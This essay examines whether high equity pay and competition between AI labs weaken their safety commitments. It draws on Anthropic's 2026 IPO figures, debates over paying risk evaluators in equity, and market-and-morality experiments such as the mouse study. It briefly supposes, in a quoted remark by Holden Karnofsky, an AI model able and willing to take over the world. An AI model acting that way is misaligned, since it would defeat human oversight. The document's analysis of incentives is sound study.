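# Do high pay and competitive markets erode the safety commitments of AI developers?

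## What AI developers promise, how their staff are paid, and what erosion would mean

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Meta has spent heavily to catch up with them. All four have acknowledged that advanced AI could cause severe harm and have promised to develop it carefully. They also compete hard for customers, computing power and researchers, and they pay many of their staff partly in shares, some of which are now worth fortunes. A promise to be careful is easy to keep when little is at stake, and the worry is that it weakens once keeping it means falling behind a rival or putting a personal fortune at risk.

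### Safety commitments

The term "safety commitment" covers both a company's published promises about testing, safeguards or pausing and a staff member's own resolve to object, delay or refuse on safety grounds.

AI companies usually set out their safety promises in a written framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ, and the companies have since revised these documents, but the basic approach is the same. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a beginner real help in building a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around the files that contain the model. If the safeguards are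 not ready, the company delays the release, or stops training, until they are. Pausing is the expensive step, because rivals carry on in the meantime.

The company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can amend the document. Some companies have also tried to build a check into their legal structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. A separate trust has the power to elect most of the board, and Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", which implies that it thinks a financial stake can bias judgment.

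A company can keep the promises in its safety framework only if its staff are willing to act on them. Someone has to report that a model failed a test, and someone more senior has to accept the delay. Staff may be willing to take some steps but not others. Raising a doubt in a meeting carries little personal risk. Withholding a sign-off carries more, and refusing an assignment more still. Resigning can mean giving up a lot of money, depending on how the employer pays.

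### How the pay works

Staff at frontier labs get a salary, often a bonus, and equity, which is pay in the form of shares, options or similar claims on the company's value. The fortunes come from equity, but cash pay can also be large. The business site CTech describes high base salaries at OpenAI and one-off bonuses for research and engineering staff that reached several million dollars in some cases.

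An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. If that price is $3 and the share later trades at $83, the holder gains $80 per share. A company can also promise the shares themselves. Both kinds of grant usually vest over time, meaning they gradually become the employee's own, and four years is a common length in the US technology industry. Many vesting schedules begin with a cliff, the first date on which any equity vests, and employees who leave before it get none. Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants* mentions that OpenAI ended a six-month wait before equity starts to vest.

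Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because there is no open market for them. Labs therefore arrange occasional sales, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anthropic held another sale in 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO* reported that investors could not buy as many shares as they wanted because so many staff kept theirs, which left those staff's wealth tied to the company's future value.

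A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), creates an open market for a company's shares, but insiders usually may not sell during a lock-up period of some months. Anthropic's lock-up was less strict than most. Staff other than the founders could sell a limited part of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026). The Greek report Enikos' *Anthropic* (2026) gives the limit as 10%. The remaining shares can be sold in stages. According to the prospectus dates listed in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), up to 303 million shares, including those of outside investors, can be sold from 15 December, followed by further batches in January and February and about 1.7 billion more after the company reports its results for 2026.

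Vesting and lock-ups give people different incentives. Someone who resigns normally forfeits unvested shares but keeps vested ones, even if they are locked up. Vesting is therefore a reason to stay in the job, but a lock-up is not. A lock-up keeps a person's wealth tied to the share price for months, even after they leave, so a former employee who is thinking of criticising the company in public still has money at stake.

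### How large the sums are

The most famous pay figure is an outlier. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years, or more than $60 million a year, to one researcher who had co-founded a start-up.

Averages are a better guide to what ordinary employees receive. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff, according to Wall Street Journal figures repeated by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public. OpenAI's stock pay equaled 46.2% of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6% for 18 technology companies.

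Anthropic's figures are larger still, because its shares now have a market price. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising more than any company had in a previous listing, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026). Banks then exercised an option to buy more shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of their own stock in the offering, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

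Reports differ on the company's total value that evening. The Associated Press gives roughly $1.75 trillion, while *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives $1.27 trillion. The two reports probably used different share counts. About 13.4 billion shares existed after the listing, which were worth $1.3 trillion at the closing price. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares, which would fit a count that includes options and other claims not yet converted into shares.

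A good part of those claims belongs to staff. Cameron, working from the company's filings, reports that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other awards, together worth close to $250 billion at the offer price. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a total of $232 billion for about 5,300 people. That averages nearly $44 million each, but early staff hold far more than recent ones. Cameron quotes outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. On those estimates, the median employee would hold roughly $10 million.

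Much of this may not have vested yet. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS, so at least four in five of its current staff joined less than two years ago. If they are on the common four-year schedule, most of them have not yet vested half of what the company granted them when they joined.

The value of the shares is also unsteady. They opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and ended the second at $88.30. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that they fell below the offer price within a week. They closed at $81.91 on 24 November. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 4 December they stood about 45% above the offer price, or around $120. An employee's 100,000 shares were therefore worth $8.2 million on 24 November and about $12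 million ten days later, a change in wealth that few salaried people ever see from news about their employer.

### Four questions in one

"Do money and competition erode safety commitments?" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether competition changes how AI developers behave. A lab that delays a model may lose customers to a lab that does not, and its staff know this. Competition also gives staff the replacement excuse, which is the argument that refusing is pointless because someone else would do the same thing. The excuse has force only when someone else really would. A person is pivotal when their choice alone changes the outcome, and an engineer who is the only one to have noticed a flaw may well be pivotal, however many rival labs there are.

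The size of the payment may also matter. Someone who would speak up on $200,000 a year might keep quiet with $10 million at stake, either because the money tempts them or because it makes it easier to believe that the risk is low. A large payment could also have the opposite effect, since a person with $10 million already in the bank can afford to resign.

The form of pay matters as well as the amount. Unlike $10 million in cash, $10 million in shares that vest over four years loses value if the company pauses development, and employees who resign forfeit any shares that have not vested.

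Finally, the jobs may draw different people. Selection means that groups differ because of who joins or leaves, even if no member changes. If a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 400 would delay a launch over a safety doubt, and it hires 4,000 more, of whom 600 would, the share falls from 40% to 20% without anyone changing their mind. Pay need not be the main influence on who takes which job. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which industry research jobs that allow publication attracted people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it.

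The remedy for any erosion depends on its cause. If the cause is the form of pay, a company could change its vesting terms without paying anyone less. If the cause is who joins the company, new terms for current staff would do little, and the company would need to look at its hiring. If the cause is competition, a single company may not be able to fix much alone.

### What would count as erosion

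Moral erosion means a fall in what people will give up to avoid harming others, caused by the setting in which they make decisions. If a person would grow more callous with age in any job, that change is not evidence that markets or share options cause moral erosion.

For a company, the closest equivalent is weakening a promise because keeping it has become costly, even though the danger it was meant to address remains. Many revisions do not fit that description. Suppose a lab has promised to pause whenever a model passes a certain written biology exam, then finds that models pass by reciting textbook facts that are no use in a laboratory. The promise was badly designed, and replacing the exam with a better test does not reduce safety. The same is true when a lab relaxes a rule after good evidence that the risk is smaller than it thought.

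Some promises are also conditional from the start. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing to mean that it will not slow down on its own. It will host outside evaluators, but the other measures for pacing AI development have to apply to the whole industry. On that reading, Anthropic breaks no promise if it continues at full speed because its rivals do, though one may think the promise too weak. Mowshowitz also complains that the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. The filing's wording is weak evidence about the company's conduct, however, since companies write such filings to reassure investors.

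To judge a revision, one would like to know whether the company would have made it even if keeping the old promise had required no sacrifice. Nobody can observe this directly, but timing offers some evidence. A change announced long before a rule starts to constrain the company is less suspect than one made the week the rule would have stopped a launch. It also helps to compare how much the company would have to give up to keep the old and new versions.

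Norm compliance means acting on a standard one recognises, which is different from holding that standard. An engineer may believe that a model needs two more weeks of testing, say so to friends, and sign it off anyway. A survey of that engineer's values would not reveal the lapse. Observers can also see erosion where there is none. Someone who ships a model after honestly concluding that it is safe has given up no principle, unless the money helped produce that conclusion.

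### Two measures

Researchers often measure how much a person will give up to avoid doing harm by their reservation price, the smallest payment for which they will accept a given harm to someone else. If a woman will let a stranger lose a day's wages for $50 but not for $49, her reservation price for that harm is $50. If buying and selling in a market lowers her price to $20, that drop is moral erosion in the strict sense.

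A large payment can defeat a commitment without weakening the person's scruples. Someone whose price for staying silent about a fault is $1 million will turn down $100,000 and accept $5 million, with the same scruples in both cases. The result is just as bad for the public as if those scruples had weakened, but the remedy differs because nothing about the person needs to change.

Researchers often compare two groups using an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If people deciding alone have an average reservation price of $60, people deciding in a market average $50, and the standard deviation in both groups is $20, then d is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.2 is a small one. Even at 0.5, the groups overlap heavily.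 With bell-shaped distributions, a random person from the first group would have a higher price than a random person from the second about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same.

A single value of d can also depend on the design of the experiment. If ten competent teams studied the same question with different harms, sums of money and kinds of market, the true effect might be 0.5 in one design and close to zero in another. This variation in the true effect across reasonable designs is called design heterogeneity. Recruiting more participants for one design does not reduce it.

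## Three views of what money and rivalry do to safety commitments

Few people who argue about the frontier labs deny that staff have a great deal of money at stake or that the companies compete hard, but they disagree about how this affects safety. The erosion view is that the pressure distorts judgement until a lab approves things it would once have refused. Defenders of the labs, including the head of Anthropic, think commercial success gives a careful company the means to make the whole industry safer. The selection view is that money changes people little and mainly affects who takes and keeps the jobs.

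### The erosion view

The argument about personal money is that pay can create a conflict of interest. Scholl (2024), in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, observed that AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so these employees stand to lose large sums if they warn that a model is unsafe.

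The sums have grown since Scholl wrote. By the outside estimates given earlier, the median Anthropic employee held roughly $10 million at the offer price. That person would lose $1 million if a delayed launch took 10% off the share price, and could lose most of the $10 million if the company gave up frontier models. But the loss comes only if the company acts on the employee's warning. A junior tester whose objection has a one in a hundred chance of stopping the launch faces an expected loss of $10,000. The conflict is worst for executives who can stop a launch alone, because they face the whole loss, usually on a much larger holding.

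Financial interests can distort safety judgments even when nobody lies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In the discussion on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, one critic doubted that it would ever be obvious in a particular case that human survival was at stake or that a given action would help. The critic wrote that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are that murky. An evaluator with shares in the developer might ask for one more study before accepting that a model is dangerous, but accept a single study as proof that it is safe, and feel honest throughout.

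The argument about companies starts from the cost of computing power. Only large technology companies and major investors can supply the money a lab needs to stay at the frontier. Those backers want a return, so they have little reason to spend billions on a model that the lab may decline to release when they could fund a competitor that would. A lab that holds back risks losing its funding, and then its researchers, who need the computing power for their work. Its leaders may sincerely believe that staying at the frontier serves safety, but that belief can justify almost any commercial step, since revenue keeps them there. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, paraphrases a critic who concludes that people thinking of joining Anthropic should treat it much like any other lab racing to build more capable models.

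Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), expects Anthropic's share price to react when its safety decisions hurt profits, which would give public shareholders a reason to pressure the company. He also sees a weakness in the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board, because the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them. Tallarita thinks founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests. Employees' equity would then give them a motive to overrule the trustees, and those whose shares carry votes could help dissolve the trust.

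Some heads of AI companies agree that the race between them is dangerous. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, called it a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and a bad thing, NPR reported. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In a January 2026 essay, he had called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

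Under the erosion view, even a lab that cared only about profit would still fund a good deal of technical safety research, because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Profit and safety conflict over measures that stop a company from doing something profitable, such as a pause or a binding law. People who hold the strong form of this view expect labs to resist or dilute such laws, and to keep a written safety policy only until it becomes inconvenient.

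That last claim probably goes too far. Breaking a public promise makes a company look untrustworthy to regulators, customers and its own staff, and can expose it to claims that it misled investors. Companies in other industries keep some expensive voluntary commitments. A more defensible claim is that companies keep a promise until they would lose too much by doing so, and that competition keeps increasing the loss.

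### The defenders' view

The idea that trade improves conduct goes back at least to Montesquieu, who wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce makes manners gentler. He also thought that people who live by commerce alone end up putting a price on the moral virtues. In his lectures on jurisprudence in the 1760s, Adam Smith argued that a merchant who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more from a reputation for cheating than he could gain by cheating one customer. Smith thought ambassadors were less honest than merchants because people who seldom deal with one another have more to gain from a trick.

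Smith's mechanism applies well to the part of an AI company's business that corporate customers see every day, since they can leave if the product leaks their data or deletes their files. But it applies poorly to rare disasters, because a customer cannot tell from daily use whether the lab skipped a test of the model's ability to help make biological weapons, and the victims of an attack may never have been customers.

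Defenders of the labs therefore need more than ordinary reputation, and Amodei proposes what he calls a "race to the top". One company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially. Customers and recruits come to look for that care, and competitors have to match it. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that to encourage this, Amodei asks candidates who accept a job because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After about five such messages, he says, the other company gets sick of hearing it and soon has a team doing the same thing.

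Some researchers do choose employers this way. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks to do nearly the same job. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) took the move as a sign that a company's safety record might come to matter in hiring alongside pay and computing power.

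It is harder to show that such losses led rivals to copy Anthropic. The account of the five messages is Amodei's own. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that several labs may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they all faced the same regulatory pressure. It would be evidence for a race to the top if a rival adopted a practice soon after losing recruits or customers for lacking it, when no law required it and no government was asking for it.

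This race is also limited in what it can achieve. A competitor gives up little by copying a testing method or hiring a safety team, but when a lab pauses, a competitor can take its customers instead of pausing too. Amodei's proposals reflect this difference, since Anthropic will host outside evaluators whatever other labs do but wants limits on the pace of development to bind the whole industry.

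#### Influence from inside

Defenders also argue that a careful company can do little good if it falls behind its competitors. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. On this view, if several companies can build powerful AI anyway, it matters a great deal whether at least one of them tests its models properly and is willing to hold one back.

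Carlsmith makes a more guarded case. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do several things that frontier companies are well placed to do, including studying frontier models and publishing the results, demonstrating frightening AI behaviour, setting good industry norms, and supporting the right regulations and pauses. He thinks these outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that the comparison is difficult, because he would also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

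He then separates the company's value from the value of his own job there. As a first approximation, he accepts that employees strengthen whatever their organisation is already doing, which is a reason not to work for harmful ones. But he thinks some people can do enough good inside a harmful company to outweigh that, and he says he knows people who do.

Critics of Anthropic could use much of his post. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and believes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else may build it anyway. That is close to the replacement excuse, and Carlsmith knows it can go wrong. He gives "I want to be part of the action" as an example of the bad version. He is also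 wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. One commenter complained that the post read like a full justification for not taking the job.

That wariness matters most because the argument for influence depends on the company using its position even when doing so hurts its business. If the company won't do that, a cautious lab at the frontier mostly just adds to the competition.

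#### Why equity might help

Another argument is that staff who own shares should want to prevent a disaster, because it would wipe out their wealth. Whether this works depends on how much the company gains by hurrying. Suppose a lab is worth 100, and releasing a model early carries a 1% chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. If the early release raises the lab's value to 105 when there is no disaster, the expected value is 0.99 × 105, or about 104, and a shareholder who cares only about money favours it. If it raises the value only to 100.5, the expected value is about 99.5, and the same shareholder prefers to wait.

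A shareholder's financial loss from a disaster doesn't include the harm to everyone else. Shares cannot fall below zero, so a shareholder loses the same amount whether the disaster only bankrupts the company or also kills a million people. Equity encourages employees to care about accidents that would hurt the company, but only while they expect to hold the shares.

Owning shares might also make an evaluator's warning more convincing. An evaluator who calls for a halt while holding millions in stock visibly stands to lose money, and colleagues may trust someone who shares their losses. One commenter under Scholl's post supported paying risk evaluators in cash but called this the strongest objection they knew. Another replied that a company should respond to the size of the risk, and that if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its risk management is already broken. That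 seems right as a standard, but in practice evaluators still have to persuade their colleagues.

Finally, wealth can make people independent enough to resign on principle. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question of departures on the day the shares began trading. But Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told NPR that so many multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

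### Carlsmith's answer on his own shares

Carlsmith wrote briefly about equity in his original post, saying he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. He recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". Scholl then asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl thought that someone helping to judge Claude's character should, as a basic precaution, make sure he would not lose huge sums if he concluded that further training or release was unsafe.

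In his reply, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict is real. People who hold equity and influence the trade-off between safety and commercial success will lose money by favouring safety, and they could lose a lot over a decision such as dropping out of the race. He said this applies to safety staff and other employees, and above all to leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He said the conflict can bias people's beliefs, for instance about a model's risks, and that even without biasing them it can give people interests that differ from the world's.

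He conceded that refusing equity would solve much of the problem, though he noted that a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. Refusing would also let outsiders see that he had no equity stake, but he cared more about whether the bias existed.

He weighed this against the money, which he said was too much to turn down casually. He valued it partly because he could give some of it away. He guessed that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, should be glad that some Anthropic employees had kept their shares, depending on how much those employees gave and to whom. He also said he wanted the money for security, freedom in later career choices, funding his own projects, helping his family, and perhaps raising children.

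Carlsmith was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. Labs could pay no one in equity, or pay only safety staff in cash of equal value. If they did neither, and safety staff had to take less money than their colleagues, safety jobs would become less attractive to good researchers who care about both safety and pay. He thought many strong researchers might care about both.

He planned to accept the equity and the conflict of interest for the time being, assuming he stayed long enough for the equity to vest. He might later give up the shares or reduce the conflict in some other way. He added that he would have a conflict even before anything vested, because he would receive shares by staying.

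The answer is unusually candid, but it does not refute the critics' main point. Carlsmith will decide whether to give up the shares while he holds them or expects to receive them, so if equity distorts judgement, it could distort that decision too. A stronger safeguard would be a decision he could not easily reverse, made before he knew what the shares would be worth.

Another Anthropic employee in the discussion went further, saying that equity had little effect on his decisions. When he argued inside the company for something commercially costly, he did not notice his shares influencing him. A critic replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee granted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him, but he thought other pressures on his judgement were far larger, such as his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside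 knowledge.

He had pledged half of his shares to charity, which reduces his private gain but still leaves him wanting the shares to rise for the charities' sake. He believed he would want this almost as much if he gave up his own shares, since colleagues with similar aims held far more. Anthropic has strengthened this incentive by matching donations. According to the same discussion, it adds three shares for every one that early employees give, on up to half of their equity, and one for every one that later employees give, on up to a quarter. A person with no selfish interest in the share price can therefore still have a strong reason to want it high.

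### The selection view

On the selection view, a lab that pays modestly and talks constantly about catastrophe will at first attract mostly people who worry about catastrophe. Once it offers very high pay, it will also attract people who would work anywhere for that money.

Anthropic's history fits this pattern. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

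Amodei seems to share the concern. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Every candidate has a culture interview. One recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero, while others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was new, although posts on an anonymous workplace site suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025.

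The interview is meant to favor applicants who are less motivated by money, but it is a weak filter. One applicant admitted that he would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Anyone who reads his account will know what to say. Some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and a coached applicant who wants the money may sound more devoted than an honest one who wants to do good.

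Pay also affects who stays. If some employees care less about their unvested shares than others do, they will find it easier to leave over a disagreement, and those who remain will care more about money on average. Departures can also move cautious people from one company to another without changing how worried researchers are overall, as when Leike, a safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic.

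Reputation can have the same effect even if pay doesn't change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". If researchers who agree with him stop applying, Anthropic's staff will become less worried about the company's work.

Selection can also work on whole companies. If investors fund only the labs that release models quickly, cautious labs shrink or never start, and the industry becomes less cautious. The argument about investors and computing power can therefore hold even if no lab abandons its principles.

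Selection and erosion can also reinforce each other. A cautious engineer who joined when most colleagues were worried about safety may find, three years later, that most are not. If the Anthropic employee in the LessWrong discussion is right that social surroundings influence judgement more than owning shares does, hiring people who come for the money could also change the views of those who did not.

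### Where the three views part

The three views differ on whether competition itself changes conduct. On the erosion view, competition makes conduct worse. Defenders of competition expect it to improve whatever customers and recruits can see. On the selection view, it mostly changes which people and companies are in the business.

A lab's decision not to pause because its rivals would carry on is hard to interpret, since an honest person might decide the same. Holden Karnofsky, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic when he said that if he ran a lab whose model might be able and willing to take over the world, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. It might lead to serious regulation, or the other companies might laugh and carry on.

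A better test is how a lab treats rules that would bind it and its competitors equally. If only rivalry keeps the lab from being more careful, it should welcome such rules. Publicly calling for them while privately working to weaken them would count heavily against the defenders. The strong version of the erosion view would be harder to maintain if a lab repeatedly supported rules that would cost it money.

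To test whether bigger sums matter, it helps to separate money a person could still lose from money already in the bank. If the erosion view is right, people with more at stake should judge the same evidence of danger more leniently, and the same person should become more lenient as their stake grows. If wealth makes people independent, staff should speak more freely once they have sold shares. If selection explains everything, a change in someone's stake should not change their judgement, and differences between employees should already have existed when they were hired. Comparing rich staff with less rich staff would not show which view is right, because the richest mostly joined earliest, when the company attracted different people.

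If unvested shares keep employees quiet about safety, resignations on safety grounds and public criticism should cluster just after large grants vest. Lock-ups could have a similar effect on criticism, and Anthropic's staged share releases from December onwards give observers dates to watch. A rise in departures alone would prove little, since people at any technology company tend to leave after collecting their shares. Safety warnings from many of those leaving would suggest that money had been keeping them quiet, whereas many contented retirements would fit the selection view better. Criticism from people who still had a lot to lose would count against the idea that vesting silences everyone, though it would not show how many others had kept quiet.

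Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters. His resignation shows that pay was not enough to keep one person at the company. Defenders can take it as a sign that staff remain free to act, and people who favour the selection view can add that the company is now slightly less cautious without him. We would need to know how many colleagues shared his doubts but stayed to judge how common such resolve is.

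Refusals by companies are also hard to interpret, because they may not lose the company money. Anthropic lost government contracts because it would not give the US military unrestricted use of its technology. It also limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills. Amodei says the company has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But Mills notes that it is unclear whether these choices cost Anthropic money overall, since its Claude app topped the US app store charts after the military dispute. If a refusal brings in as much money as it loses, that supports Smith's view of reputation but is little evidence of what the company would do if it expected an overall loss. A better test would be a refusal that its leaders expected to lose the company its lead, in a matter that customers would never hear about.

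## Do market settings weaken moral restraint? The mouse experiment and its replications

The erosion view assumes that people who compete and bargain become more willing to let others come to harm. This is hard to test in AI companies because nobody can randomly assign engineers to competitive or sheltered ones. Economists can run a similar test on a small scale. They offer people money to allow a real harm, have some decide alone and others in a market, and compare how many accept. Much of this research goes back to one experiment with mice.

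### Ten euros or a mouse's life

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) gave people in Bonn a real choice between money and the life of a mouse. Before deciding, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, who later ran their own version with a different harm, explain in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020) that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died. Falk and Szech bought and looked after the mice that participants saved.

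Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse die, or give up the money and save the mouse. Their instructions, which Econlib's *of mice and men* (2013) quotes in translation, described a healthy young mouse that could expect to live about two years.

Others bargained in pairs over how to split 20 euros. One was the seller of the mouse and the other the buyer, and either could post an offer or accept the other's. If they agreed, both took their money and the mouse died; otherwise, neither got anything and the mouse lived. They played ten rounds, and the experimenters carried out only one, picked at random. Another group traded in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013).

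Of the 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46.0%) took the 10 euros and let the mouse die. In the two-person market, 26 of 36 sellers (72.2%) were willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less. Willingness was also much higher in the larger market than among people who decided alone, and prices in that market fell steeply over the rounds. The setting made little difference for goods without a moral side, which is evidence against the explanation that bargaining makes people accept lower prices for anything.

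With only 36 sellers, the true share in the market could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%. Still, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. By a standard conversion, the gap equals a Cohen's d of about 0.6, slightly more than a medium effect.

### Was it the market?

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that Falk and Szech had labelled their market and non-market conditions the wrong way round. In most real markets, people do not bargain. A shopper who sees ordinary chocolate next to a more expensive fair-trade bar takes both prices as given and decides whether the cause is worth the difference. Someone deciding alone whether to accept 10 euros for a mouse's life is in the same position. Bargaining is more typical of diplomacy or of wage talks between unions and employers. On this reading, the experiment shows that people are more scrupulous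 in markets than outside them.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a market. Economists have no agreed definition, but a decision that affects no other trader and involves no rival is an odd example. For AI developers, it is more useful to ask which experimental situation resembles theirs. An engineer who can only accept or decline a standard share package is close to the person deciding alone. A lab that negotiates a release date with a large customer, or a star researcher who uses one employer's offer to bargain with another, is closer to the bargaining pair.

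Breyer and Weimann also wanted to judge each arrangement by the share of mice that died in it. The shares were nearly the same, at 45.9% for people deciding alone and 47.7% for pairs. But a pair's mouse dies only if both people agree, so either one can save it. If bargaining didn't change anyone's scruples, pairs should have killed fewer mice.

Falk and Szech calculated that 21.1% of pairs would make a deal if bargaining left people's scruples unchanged. This is the chance that both members of a random pair would accept 10 euros (45.9% × 45.9%). Breyer and Weimann replied that this is too low, since someone who wants 14 euros can still make a deal with someone who is content with 6. They are right, but no deal is possible unless both people would accept some sum up to 20 euros. For 47.7% of pairs to agree without any change in scruples, at least 69% of people would have to accept such a sum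 when deciding alone, because 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.48. In the one-round version of the later experiment by Bartling and his colleagues, 62% of people deciding outside a market were willing to accept up to 20 Swiss francs, which would limit deals to 38% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the harm and the currency were different, but it suggests that people who bargained lost some restraint even though the death counts were similar.

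Breyer and Weimann had a better objection about what caused the loss. Falk and Szech had changed several things at once. People who decided alone faced a fixed price, carried the whole responsibility and made one choice that was certain to count. People in the market negotiated the price, shared the responsibility and made ten choices, each with a one in ten chance of counting. Any of these differences could have affected the result. *Morals and Markets*, a reply in *Libertarian Papers* with the same title as the original paper, makes the same objection and also questions whether a laboratory can simulate a market or measure moral erosion at all. An experiment can settle the narrower objection about what caused the loss.

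### One round or ten

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the effect of the market from the effect of the number of rounds. Students in Zurich could either receive up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. To check that people saw this as a moral choice, the researchers asked a separate group of 62 students how most others would judge someone who took the 20 francs. All but one expected most others to judge it socially inappropriate.

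In the market version, two people had three minutes to agree on a split of the 20 francs, and an agreement cancelled the donation. In the non-market version, one person said, for every whole-franc split with a passive partner, whether they would accept it in place of the donation. Both versions involved the same money, number of people and possible splits. The researchers ran each version once with some students and ten times with others, which gave four groups of about a hundred decision-makers.

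They first repeated Falk and Szech's comparison of one round outside a market with ten rounds inside one. The share of people with a reservation price of 10 francs or less rose from 41.2% to 74.5%, almost the same increase as with the mice. They then compared groups that had played the same number of rounds. The table shows the share with a reservation price of 10 francs or less in each group.

| Setting | One round | Ten rounds, using each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, using each person's median price |
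|---|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

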